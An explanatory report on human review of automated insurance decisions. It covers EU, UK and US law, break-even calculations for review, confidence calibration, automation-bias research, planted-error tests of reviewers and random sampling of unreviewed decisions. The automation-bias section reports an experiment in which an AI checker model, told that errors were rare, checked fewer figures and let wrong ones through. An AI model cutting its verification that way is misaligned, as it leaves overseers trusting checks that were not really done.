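### European and UK law

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to all types of insurance, but its Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. It gives people the right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A firm using the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give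 their side and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data. An insurer might argue that automatic refusals are necessary for its contracts, but this is hard to argue when its own staff could do the same work.

Putting a person at the end of the process doesn't always avoid Article 22. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score automatically was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, a supplier's fraud score could count as the decision if claims handlers almost always follow it. The court didn't specify how often a lender would have to follow the score.

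The UK relaxed its version of this rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Firms may generally let software make significant decisions alone, provided they tell the customer, let her comment on the decision and contest it, and offer human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", so a decision that a person quickly signs off would probably still count as solely automated.

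The EU AI Act covers much less of the insurance business, but it applies even when a person makes the final decision. It classes AI as high-risk when insurers use it to assess risks and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. This leaves out home insurance and most claims handling. The system's design must let the people overseeing it understand its limits, override it, stop it and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The insurer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, but those people don't have to examine every application. The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

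### The break-even error rate

Where the law leaves the choice to the insurer, it can calculate whether review is worth the money. Suppose an automation is wrong in a share *e* of cases, reviewers catch a share *k* of its errors, and each error costs *L*. Reviewing one case then saves *e* × *k* × *L* on average. Review pays for itself if this is more than the cost of a review, which gives

break-even error rate = cost of a review ÷ (catch rate × cost of an error)

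If the automation's error rate is higher than this, reviewing every case costs less than the errors it prevents. The table applies the formula to the invented insurer's household claims.

| | Payments | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even error rate | 12 ÷ (0.6 × 400) = 5% | 30 ÷ (0.6 × 3,000) = 1.7% |
| Actual error rate | 2% | 5% |
| Yearly cost of reviewing every case | $384,000 | $240,000 |
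| Yearly cost of the errors prevented | $153,600 | $720,000 |
| Net result | Loses $230,400 | Saves $480,000 |

The insurer should review every refusal but not every payment. Reviewing a payment costs $12 but would prevent only $8 of error on average (2% × $400), even if reviewers caught every mistake.

The result for refusals depends heavily on the catch rate. If reviewers catch 20% of errors instead of 60%, the break-even error rate rises to 30 ÷ (0.2 × 3,000) = 5%, which equals the actual error rate. The insurer would then spend $240,000 on reviews to prevent $240,000 of errors. At any lower catch rate, it would lose money on the reviews while telling customers that a person had checked every refusal.

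Reviewers also make mistakes. If they overturn 2% of the 7,600 correct refusals and each mistake costs $900, wrong payments rise by $136,800 and the yearly saving falls to $343,200.

### What the cost test leaves out

The formula gives very different answers depending on whose losses the insurer counts. Suppose a typical wrongly refused claim is worth $900, 10% of these customers appeal and win, and each appeal costs the insurer $500 to handle. The insurer keeps the $900 in the other 90% of cases, so it gains an average of $760 from a wrong refusal (0.9 × 900 − 0.1 × 500), before counting lawsuits, fines and lost customers. An insurer that counted only its own short-term costs would never review a refusal. The $3,000 in the example makes sense only if it includes the harm to the customer. Somebody other than the manager who pays for the reviews should set that figure.

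Rare, very large losses are easy to underestimate. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 underwriting errors cost $500 and one costs $2 million. The true average is about $2,500, but a sample of 300 errors has a 74% chance of containing no large ones, and the insurer would then estimate the average at $500. If a review costs $20 and catches 60% of errors, the insurer would calculate a break-even error rate of 6.7% instead of the correct 1.3%.

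Some harm is also irreversible. If the insurer wrongly refuses to repair a floor, paying six months later undoes much of the damage, but a patient who went without rehabilitation may never recover as well as she would have. A homeowner whose insurer wrongly cancels her policy may discover the mistake only after a fire. It's reasonable to require a person to approve decisions like these before they take effect, even if errors seem to do little harm on average.

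An acceptable average error rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose 1,600 of the 32,000 payments go to customers who write in Spanish, and 320 of those payments are wrong. The error rate is 20% for this group, about 1% for everyone else and still 2% overall. Reviewing only this group's payments would cost $19,200 and prevent $76,800 of errors. The insurer should therefore calculate the break-even rate separately for groups that might differ.

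A separate calculation can still be unfair. Errors on small claims cost less money, so the formula assigns less review to people with cheaper belongings, although losing $400 may hurt them more. If an automation discriminates unlawfully, the insurer has to fix it even if that saves no money.

### Choosing which cases go to a person

The simplest routing rule sends a case to a person based on its outcome, such as when the software is about to refuse a claim. The software has already determined the outcome, so the rule is easy to enforce and to explain to a regulator. It must also cover partial refusals, such as paying $500 on a valid claim for $900. Its main weakness is that nobody reviews claims paid in full, even when the payment is wrong.

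Sending only large payments to a reviewer limits those losses. If 2% of payments are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, a $12 review pays for itself when an error would cost more than $1,000 (12 ÷ (0.02 × 0.6)). If the overpayment is typically four-ninths of a wrong payment, as with a $400 error on a $900 payment, the insurer should review payments above $2,250. This assumes that large payments are wrong as often as small ones, which the insurer would need to check. Fraudsters could also avoid review by keeping payments below the threshold.

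Another option is to send unusual cases to a person, such as the first claim under a new policy wording or an invoice in an unfamiliar format. Software can measure how different a claim is from those in the test set. This helps because a generative model may give a confident answer to a case it has never handled correctly. But many unusual claims are valid, and this check would miss a faulty rule about leaking hoses, which would affect familiar claims.

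Sending reviewers the decisions with low model confidence can be the most efficient method, because they spend their time on the cases most likely to be wrong. It works only if the model makes more errors when its confidence is low.

An organisation can combine these methods. The invented insurer could send a person every refusal and any payment that is large, unusual or uncertain. It would still need to check a random sample of the remaining payments, because all four rules could miss the same error.

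### Checking a model's stated confidence

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In symbols, P(correct | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*. For example, 97% of the payments it makes with 97% confidence should be correct.

A model may not meet this standard. A predictive model calculates a probability from past cases, which may differ from the current ones. If somebody asks a generative model for a confidence score, the score is generated text like the rest of its answer and may have little connection with its accuracy. The insurer could instead run the model several times and measure how often the answers agree, but the model may make the same mistake about the policy every time.

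The insurer also needs to know what a confidence score measures. Text recognition may correctly read $1,150 on an invoice with 99% confidence even though the invoice is forged. The chance of an error grows with the number of fields a decision relies on, as it does with the number of automations in a chain.

To check calibration, the insurer takes a random sample of past decisions and has handlers work out the correct answers, as they did for the test cases. It then groups the decisions by stated confidence and counts the errors in each group. The table shows an invented result for 2,000 payments.

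| Stated confidence | Payments | Errors expected from the stated confidence | Errors found | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,700 | 17 | 13 | 0.8% |
| 97% | 200 | 6 | 16 | 8% |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 11 | 11% |

The break-even error rate for payments is 5%. An insurer that trusted the stated confidence would review only the 90% group, because 97% confidence implies a 3% error rate. The actual results show it should probably review the 97% group as well. The sample is small, so that group's true error rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 13%.

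If the full year looks like the sample, reviewing both groups means checking 4,800 payments. This would cost $57,600 and prevent $103,680 of errors, whereas reviewing all 32,000 payments would lose money.

Confidence scores need to be well calibrated, but they also need to be generally lower for wrong decisions than for right ones. If 2% of payments are wrong, a model that reported 98% confidence for every payment would be perfectly calibrated, but it would give the insurer no way to choose which ones to review. The insurer should check the scores for payments and refusals separately, and repeat the check whenever the model changes.

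### Letting software pay but not refuse

Many insurers could simplify this with one rule: software may pay a claim, but only a person may refuse one. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* sets a similar rule for health insurance. AI may help speed up approvals, but a licensed clinician or other competent professional must review and approve any refusal based on medical necessity. California's law is less clear about approvals. The state's guidance allows only clinicians to determine medical necessity, which, read literally, could include approving care.

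The rule suits the invented insurer because a wrong refusal costs it much more than a wrong payment. The rule also gets money quickly to customers with simple, valid claims.

However, reviewing only refusals adds a cost to refusing that paying doesn't have, which can bias the automation towards payment. Suppose a proposed refusal always costs $30 to review and the reviewer is always right. To minimise its costs, the insurer would automatically pay any claim whose amount, multiplied by the chance that it is invalid, is less than $30. It would pay a $100 claim with a 29% chance of being invalid, but would accept only about a 3% chance on a $900 claim. Honest customers eventually pay for the invalid claims through their premiums, but this may still be a sensible way to handle small claims, as long as the insurer chooses it deliberately and watches for people who submit many of them.

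Managers can add to this bias if they reward teams for a high rate of straight-through processing. Under this rule, only payments can go straight through, so the easiest way to meet the target is to pay more of the doubtful claims.

A backlog of refusals creates similar pressure. The insurer normally refuses about 32 claims per working day. If its reviewers can handle 40 a day and a storm triples the number of proposed refusals for two weeks, 560 cases will be left waiting. Clearing them would take another 70 working days after refusals return to their normal rate. Customers whose valid claims the software had marked for refusal would have to wait, and managers might encourage reviewers to hurry. The Iowa and Washington laws restrict AI's role in delaying care as well as in refusing it. A home insurer could follow their example by counting long delays and repeated requests for documents as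 adverse decisions.

Some refusals may not need a person. Suppose 2,000 of the insurer's 8,000 refusals were made on the grounds that the policy had expired, and only ten of these were wrong. Reviewing them would cost $60,000 and prevent about $18,000 of errors. The other 6,000 contain 390 errors, so reviewing only those would prevent more errors per dollar than reviewing all 8,000. But a misread date could make a valid policy look expired. Before refusing, the software could ask the customer to confirm the date and send any disagreement to a person.

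The equivalent rule in underwriting, that software may accept but only a person may decline, is harder to justify on cost. In the earlier example, 1,500 of the 6,000 declined home insurance applicants (25%) were declined wrongly, and each would have brought in $150 a year. If a review costs $30 and catches 60% of errors, the break-even error rate is 30 ÷ (0.6 × 150) = 33%, so review wouldn't pay for itself. If the typical customer stayed for three years, each error would cost $450 and the break-even rate would fall to 11%, so review would easily pay for itself. Neither calculation includes the harm to an applicant who can't get a mortgage without home insurance.

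## Making human review catch errors

Reviewing every refusal at the invented insurer makes sense if reviewers catch 60% of the automation's errors, but if they catch only 20%, the reviews barely pay for themselves. A real catch rate could easily be that low, because people who see a machine's answer first tend to agree with it, and many firms organise review in ways that make disagreeing harder.

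### Why a reviewer may catch very little

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, according to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). A claims reviewer makes an error of commission when she approves a refusal that the software got wrong, and an error of omission when she misses a forged invoice because the fraud model didn't flag it. Much of the early evidence came from medicine, where Goddard and colleagues reviewed studies of decision-support software in 2012. Language models may make the problem worse, because they can make a wrong answer more credible by explaining it fluently, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out.

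Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well 2,784 online workers could check greenhouse gas emissions figures. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure presented as an AI's answer, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written these answers themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models make on such tables. They scored the workers on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong answer.

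The workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the answers that broke the rules on which emissions to count, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. This is worrying for an insurer, because refusing a claim for a burst hose as a gradual leak is a similar mistake. Every fact in the file may be correct, but the automation has misapplied the policy.

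Half the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer answers and missed more errors than the other half. They also rejected fewer correct answers, so their overall accuracy was no worse, but the invented insurer would be worse off because wrong refusals cost much more than wrong payments. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no meaningful difference.

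Experts also follow bad advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could change their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases. In the other 38, about 7% of all assessments, it introduced a mistake. The rate must have been higher among cases where the AI was wrong, since the 560 include cases where it was right. Time pressure didn't make these mistakes more common, but it seemed to make them larger.

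Claims handlers may do better than these experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did work that matched their real jobs. Some people also have the opposite bias. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports experiments where evaluators preferred texts labelled human to identical texts labelled AI. A reviewer with that bias could overturn an AI's correct refusals.

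But errors are harder to catch in a claims department than in an experiment because they are rarer. More than half of the scored answers in Beck and colleagues' test were wrong, compared with 5% of the insurer's refusals. A reviewer who handles 12 refusals a day will see about three wrong ones a week, and she can be right 95% of the time by approving every refusal. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals, as radar operators did, missed more of them as time went on.

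Reviewers may also check less when they expect few errors. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had one AI model check briefs that another had drafted from company filings. Given the drafter's true error rate, the checker let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it the rate was a tenth of that, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. A manager who tells reviewers that the software is nearly always right could plausibly cause the same problem, though the experiment didn't test people.

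Even a suspicious reviewer who relies on an agent's summary, as in Allianz's Project Nemo, can't spot a missing fact without the customer's original email. A reviewer may also spot an error but need approval from the manager who built the automation before she can correct it. Or she may have the authority to correct it but avoid using it because her targets reward speed or agreement, as naviHealth's allegedly did.

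### Whether adding a person improves the result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). This loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a claims reviewer does.

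Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI improved on the better of the two when people were stronger at the task (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the better one when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments they describe, the AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and people were 55% accurate. Together they reached 69%, four percentage points below the AI alone. With bird photographs, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

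Generative AI doesn't seem to have changed this. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 420 more recent papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the data may contain errors. Still, the findings are more believable because they agree with the 2024 result.

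For the insurer, the relevant comparison is between the automation alone and the automation with a reviewer. If *e* is the automation's error rate, *k* the catch rate and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns, review reduces the number of errors only when

*e* × *k* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

If 5% of refusals are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of those, she can wrongly overturn up to 3.2% of correct refusals before she creates more errors than she removes. If the automation improves until only 1% of refusals are wrong, that limit falls to 0.6%. An insurer may still accept more errors in total if the new ones cost less than the ones removed, but to decide, it needs to know the rate of wrongful overturns (*f*) as well as the catch rate (*k*).

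Dividing the work between people and AI may help more than having a person repeat what the AI did. In the 2026 analysis, human-AI combinations performed better when each handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The insurer could use software to check dates and arithmetic, and have handlers judge whether the customer's account fits the policy wording.

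### Rising volume and shrinking attention

Review often becomes less thorough because the volume of work grows faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined a software company whose chief technology officer wanted each engineer to complete twice as many code changes with AI. The study covered 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

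People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. AI reviewed 84% of changes, up from about 19%.

He et al. found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and bug fixes didn't become more common after AI-written changes. This could mean much of the earlier review was unnecessary, or that AI reviewers were catching the errors. However, these measures miss some defects and gradual damage to the code. A software company also usually finds out when its product breaks, while an insurer may never hear about a wrong refusal.

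Lijo's model of checking, which borrows a formula from search theory, can help estimate how much a rushed review costs. If a reviewer searches steadily and takes *κ* minutes on average to find an error that is there, her chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

catch rate = 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Suppose the insurer's $30 review takes 30 minutes and catches 60% of errors, which makes *κ* about 33 minutes. The table shows what happens at other speeds, assuming six hours of review a day and no wrongly overturned refusals.

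| Minutes per refusal | Refusals per reviewer per day | Catch rate | Wrong refusals missed a year | Net saving a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 26% | 295 | $236,000 |
| 15 | 24 | 37% | 253 | $321,000 |
| 30 | 12 | 60% | 160 | $480,000 |
| 60 | 6 | 84% | 64 | $528,000 |

The table supports a cap of about 12 refusals per reviewer per day, or fewer. If a backlog builds up, the cap forces managers to borrow staff or let customers wait. Otherwise they may cut each review to ten minutes, and the insurer would then miss most of the wrong refusals.

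Slower reviews probably help less than the table suggests. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between the time people spent on the task and their accuracy, and extra time won't help a reviewer who doesn't understand the rule.

### Designing the review

Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the AI's answer reduces overreliance, according to the research that *Trusting the Tool* summarises. At the insurer, the reviewer would read the claim and record whether she would pay it before the software showed its decision. If they disagreed, a second handler could decide. The pathology experts also made their own estimates first and still made 38 harmful switches, so this doesn't fully prevent overreliance. But recording both answers shows how often the AI changes a reviewer's mind and whether those changes are correct.

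Hiding the software's decision from the reviewer doesn't work if her queue contains only refusals, because she already knows what it decided. The insurer could mix in some claims that the software has marked for payment. Reviewing 2,000 of these a year at $30 each would cost $60,000, adding a quarter to the $240,000 it spends on reviewing refusals. It could instead hide the decision only in the most serious or doubtful cases.

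An organisation can also show the reviewer evidence instead of a confidence score. A score of 97% indicates how much to trust the software but gives her nothing to check. If she sees a link to the relevant sentence in the customer's email beside the policy clause that the software applied, she can check the decision herself. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations or confidence scores, but in 2026 they found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. A possible reason for these different results, given in *Trusting the Tool*, is that explanations can increase overreliance but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task.

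The screen should also make agreeing and disagreeing equally easy. If a reviewer can confirm a refusal with one click but must write a paragraph to overturn it, she has a reason to confirm. The insurer could require one sentence for either choice.

There is less evidence for rotating reviewers, but the reasoning is sensible. Someone who checks refusals for two hours and then handles new claims from the beginning has less time to get bored, and keeps practising the judgement that review needs. Assigning cases at random also makes it possible to compare reviewers. If one overturns 8% of refusals and another 1%, the difference probably comes from the reviewers rather than the claims. Rotation shouldn't bring in people who don't know the product, because they would be more attentive but less competent.

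### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

Airport security staff see fictional weapons on their X-ray screens, which test whether they are paying attention. An insurer can test its reviewers in a similar way:

1. Select past claims for which experienced handlers have agreed on the correct answer.
2. Give some of them a realistic wrong decision, such as refusing a burst hose as a gradual leak.
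3. Put these claims into the normal queue, where reviewers can't distinguish them from real ones.
4. Block any letter, payment or change to the customer's record.
5. Count how many errors reviewers correct, then show them the ones they missed.

Reviewers should know that the insurer does this, though not which cases it has planted. Suppose they find 30 of 50 planted errors. The estimated catch rate is 60%, and its 95% margin of error is

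1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) = 0.136

or about 14 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Even at 46%, the break-even error rate for refusals is only 2.2% (30 ÷ (0.46 × 3,000)), well below the actual 5%, so 50 planted errors are enough to justify reviewing every refusal. Estimating the rate to within five points would take about 370.

Fifty planted errors are too few to judge individual reviewers. If five people each see ten, someone whose true catch rate is 60% still has about a one-in-six chance of finding four or fewer, so a low score may be bad luck and is weak grounds for discipline.

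The types of error planted matter as much as the number. Suppose the insurer's reviewers perform like the workers in Beck and colleagues' study, catching 82% of typing errors and 31% of misapplied rules. They would catch about 72% of the errors in a test with 40 typing errors and 10 misapplied rules, but only about 41% if those numbers were reversed. The planted errors should therefore match the mix of mistakes the automation makes, as far as the insurer knows it. Planting too many can also inflate the catch rate, because reviewers look harder when errors are common.

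The insurer needs to plant some correct refusals too. Otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by overturning everything.

### What an override rate can't show

The override rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer changes the automation's output, is much easier to collect because the software already records it. But it depends on both the quality of the automation and the quality of the review. The table shows three situations that all produce an override rate of about 1%, assuming every override is correct.

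| Situation | Automation's error rate | Catch rate | Wrong refusals left among 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate automation, attentive reviewer | 1.1% | 90% | 9 |
| Less accurate automation, inattentive reviewer | 5% | 20% | 320 |
| Faulty automation, reviewer who barely looks | 10% | 10% | 720 |

A higher rate isn't necessarily better either, because some overrides are mistakes. With the same symbols as before,

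override rate = *e* × *k* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

If the insurer's reviewers catch 60% of wrong refusals and overturn 2% of correct ones, the override rate is 4.9%. Almost 40% of those overrides turn a correct refusal into a wrong payment. A minimum override rate would encourage more of these mistakes.

Planted cases make the override rate useful, because they provide estimates of *k* and *f*. The insurer can then rearrange the formula to estimate the automation's error rate:

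*e* = (override rate − *f*) ÷ (*k* − *f*)

Suppose reviewers override 1% of an automation's outputs, find 10 of 50 planted errors (20%), and almost never overturn a correct output. The automation's estimated error rate is then 5% (0.01 ÷ 0.2). With only 50 planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 11%, but even 3% is too high to conclude that the automation is almost never wrong.

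### Three questions for an examiner

State insurance examiners may soon ask about these details. The September draft of the NAIC's AI Risk Evaluation Supplement asked insurers whether there was a human in the loop and how they found errors. It also asked whether they had cut staff when they introduced the AI, which is useful because cuts can leave too few reviewers. Version 7.0, whose adoption is unconfirmed, adds three questions about whether the review is real, according to Legal 500:

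- Does the reviewer have the authority to reverse, change or escalate a decision, and do documented overrides actually happen?
- Does the reviewer have the experience and qualifications to evaluate how the AI tool performs?
- Does the design of the process support effective oversight, and can the insurer show that it works?

The table applies these questions to two ways in which the invented insurer might review its 8,000 refusals.

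| | Good process | Nominal process |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The reviewer can pay the claim herself. The log shows 392 overrides last year, with reasons. | The reviewer can only recommend payment to a manager with a target for closing claims. The log shows 80 overrides and no reasons. |
| Competence | Experienced household claims handlers, who have studied the automation's past mistakes | Temporary staff, after half a day learning to use the screen |
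| Evidence | Original documents on screen, 12 cases a day, and 30 of 50 planted errors found | A one-line summary, 200 cases a day, and an override rate of 1% |

A person reviews cases in both processes, but in the nominal one the reviewer has less than two minutes per case and can't overturn anything alone. An examiner can uncover much of this by asking about authority, including who approved the 80 overrides.

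The question about evidence is easier to evade. Version 7.0 gives two examples of suitable measures: the override rate and the escalation rate, which is the share of cases that reviewers pass to someone more senior. An insurer with the nominal process could present its 1% override rate as proof that the automation is accurate. To check this, an examiner should also ask for the results of tests with planted errors, or for similar evidence that reviewers notice mistakes.

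### Who takes the blame

Critics say that requiring human review often does little except give the firm someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The reviewer in the nominal process fits this description because her name is on every refusal, even though somebody else chose the software, wrote the one-line summaries and gave her 200 cases a day. The firm can also use her signature to argue to a court or regulator that a person made the decision.

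Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) argue in *The CASE Framework* that the problem is structural, because people without help can't properly oversee a large number of AI agents and their oversight becomes ceremonial. They draw on a principle from cybernetics, the study of control systems, which holds that a controller needs at least as many possible responses as there are kinds of disturbance to deal with. They propose keeping human oversight and giving people tools that let them supervise more. The argument is mainly theoretical, and it applies more strongly to agents that choose their own actions than to an automation that can only pay or refuse a claim.

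The criticism is a good reason to reject nominal review, but removing the reviewer wouldn't make the firm more accountable. In the insurer's good process, the reviewer corrects 240 of the 400 wrong refusals a year, and those customers get their money. Giving reviewers some responsibility may also keep them attentive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the size of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

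It is fairer to hold the reviewer responsible for reading the file and giving her honest judgement, and the automation's owner responsible for the catch rate. Even the good process misses 160 wrong refusals a year, each approved by a named reviewer. The insurer chose that number when it set the caseload and the budget, so it shouldn't treat the misses as 160 individual failures by reviewers. If planted errors show that the catch rate has fallen to 20%, the owner should have to reduce the caseload, improve the screen or stop the automation from refusing claims.

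## Checking a sample of unreviewed decisions

Planted errors test only the cases that a reviewer sees. Most payments at the invented insurer are made without review, and few customers report an overpayment, so nobody would notice if the automation started making more mistakes. Appeals don't show the overall error rate either, because they come from an unrepresentative minority of refused customers. The insurer therefore needs to take a random sample of finished decisions, have experienced handlers decide those cases again, and estimate the error rate from their answers. Life insurers' random holdouts use the same principle.

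The examples below assume that nobody reviews any of the insurer's 32,000 household payments a year.

### Defining an error

The error rate depends heavily on what the insurer counts as an error. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six AI models on 3,780 synthetic car, property and health claims. The weakest model made the wrong decision on whether to pay in 26% of cases. Its error rate rose to 52% when a wrong amount also counted as an error.

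A model can also make the correct decision to pay or refuse a claim despite misjudging at least one of the rules behind it. This happened in 48% to 67% of the cases, depending on the model. The amount could still be wrong. Even when it is right, the same misjudgement might change the outcome of the next claim, so the insurer should record such mistakes separately from wrong outcomes.

The invented insurer counts a payment as wrong if it owed nothing, if the amount is off by more than $25, or if the automation paid without asking for a document it needed. The insurer writes this definition down before drawing any cases, so that the automation's owner can't argue afterwards that awkward cases shouldn't count as errors.

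### Drawing and judging the cases

Every payment should have the same chance of selection. NAIC's *Revisions to Section D. Standards of Chapter 14* (2014), draft guidance for insurance examiners, gives examples of how this goes wrong. An examiner might skip the files on the bottom shelf because they are hard to reach, and so miss all of one claims handler's work. A company's programmers might supply a list that happens to omit claims closed without payment.

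Somebody other than the automation's owner should draw the sample, preferably from the payment ledger, because the automation's log may omit cases where it malfunctioned. If a file is incomplete, they shouldn't replace it with a complete one, since the missing document may be why the automation made a mistake.

Handlers then decide each case from the original documents, without seeing the automation's answer. The insurer mixes in some refused claims so that handlers can't guess the answer, and leaves those claims out of the payment estimate. A handler who only reads the file can still miss a good forgery of an invoice, so in a few cases the insurer should also phone the repairer or inspect the damage.

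The handlers will make mistakes too. Four claims experts judged about a tenth of the InsClaimBench case families without seeing the reference answers, and their decisions on whether to pay were right about 97% of the time. If the handlers are wrong as often, their error rate of about 3% will be higher than the 2% that the insurer is trying to measure.

On individual judgements, such as whether an exclusion applied, the two experts in each pair agreed about 91% of the time. They would have agreed 52% to 55% of the time by chance, given how often each answered yes. Cohen's kappa, which scales agreement so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, was about 0.8. Agreement can be lower when the categories are vaguer. In *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians scored what a language model had extracted from synthetic medical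 claims, and their agreement was only moderate.

When a handler and the automation disagree, a senior handler should choose between the two answers without knowing which is which. This removes many of the handlers' mistakes from the error count, but it misses cases where both gave the same wrong answer. A second handler can find some of those by judging a random tenth of the cases on which the first handler and the automation agreed.

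### Turning a count into a range

Suppose the handlers check 300 payments and find six errors. The estimated error rate is 2%, but another 300 payments would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If *p* is the share of errors in the sample, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the ends of the range are

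(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For six errors in 300, the range is about 0.9% to 4.3%, or roughly 300 to 1,400 wrong payments a year. The range is wide, but all of it is below the 5% break-even error rate for payments. The insurer can be fairly confident that reviewing every payment would cost more than it saved.

The simpler margin of error that the insurer used for planted errors works poorly when errors are rare. If the sample contains no errors, it gives a range of 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the automation never makes mistakes. The rule of three works better here. If *n* random cases contain no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so for 150 cases it is below about 2%. If the rate were 2%, the chance of finding no errors in 150 cases would be only about 5% (0.98¹⁵⁰).

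The width of the range depends mostly on how many cases the handlers check, and very little on their share of the total. Checking 300 of 30,000 payments is almost as informative as checking 300 of 3,000. A rule such as "check 1% of everything" therefore gives a small automation far too few checks.

The NAIC draft saves effort by having examiners sample in two stages. An examiner first checks whether a small sample is enough to rule out an error rate above 7% for claims. If it isn't, the examiner draws a larger sample to estimate the rate. A first sample of 42 claims without an error would be enough, since the chance of finding no errors at a 7% error rate is just under 5% (0.93⁴²).

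For states that punish unfair claims handling only when it is a general business practice, the draft presumes that an error rate above 7% indicates one, but says a lower rate isn't automatically legal. The invented insurer's refusals, 5% of which are wrong before review, would fall below this benchmark even though 400 customers a year would lose money they were owed.

### Weighting extra checks on large or unusual cases

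The insurer may want to check large payments more often because each mistake costs more. This is sensible, but it makes the sample unrepresentative. Suppose 2,000 of the 32,000 payments are large, and the handlers check 200 large payments and 200 ordinary ones. Large payments then make up half of the sample but only one sixteenth of all payments.

| | Large payments | Ordinary payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
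| Payments a year | 2,000 | 30,000 | 32,000 |
| Checked | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Errors found | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| Payments that each check represents | 10 | 150 | |
| Estimated errors a year | 190 | 450 | 640 |

The correct estimate of the error rate is 640 ÷ 32,000, or 2%. Dividing 22 errors by 400 checks, without weighting, gives 5.5%, which is above the break-even rate and might persuade the insurer to start reviewing every payment. The insurer needs to apply the same weighting if it checks extra cases because they are unusual, such as invoices in a new format.

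The extra checks are still useful. If a wrong large payment costs $1,000 on average, the 190 such errors account for $190,000 of the $256,000 the insurer loses each year to wrong payments. But the estimate of the overall error rate now depends on only three errors among the ordinary payments, and a fourth would have raised it from 2% to almost 2.5%.

### Sharing the budget across 300 automations

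Suppose the insurer can spend 500 hours a month on these checks, which is the work of a little over three full-time staff. If each check takes 15 minutes, the insurer can do 2,000 a month. The last column of the table shows what the insurer could conclude about a single automation if a year of checks on that automation found no errors.

| Tier | Automations | Monthly checks on each | Total checks a month | Hours a month | With 95% confidence, one automation's error rate is below |
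|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15 | 100 | 1,500 | 375 | 0.25% |
| Medium | 45 | 5 | 225 | 56 | 5% |
| Low | 240 | 1 | 240 | 60 | 22% |

The other 35 checks can go to cases someone has reason to suspect. The insurer should leave these cases out of its estimates, because it didn't choose them at random.

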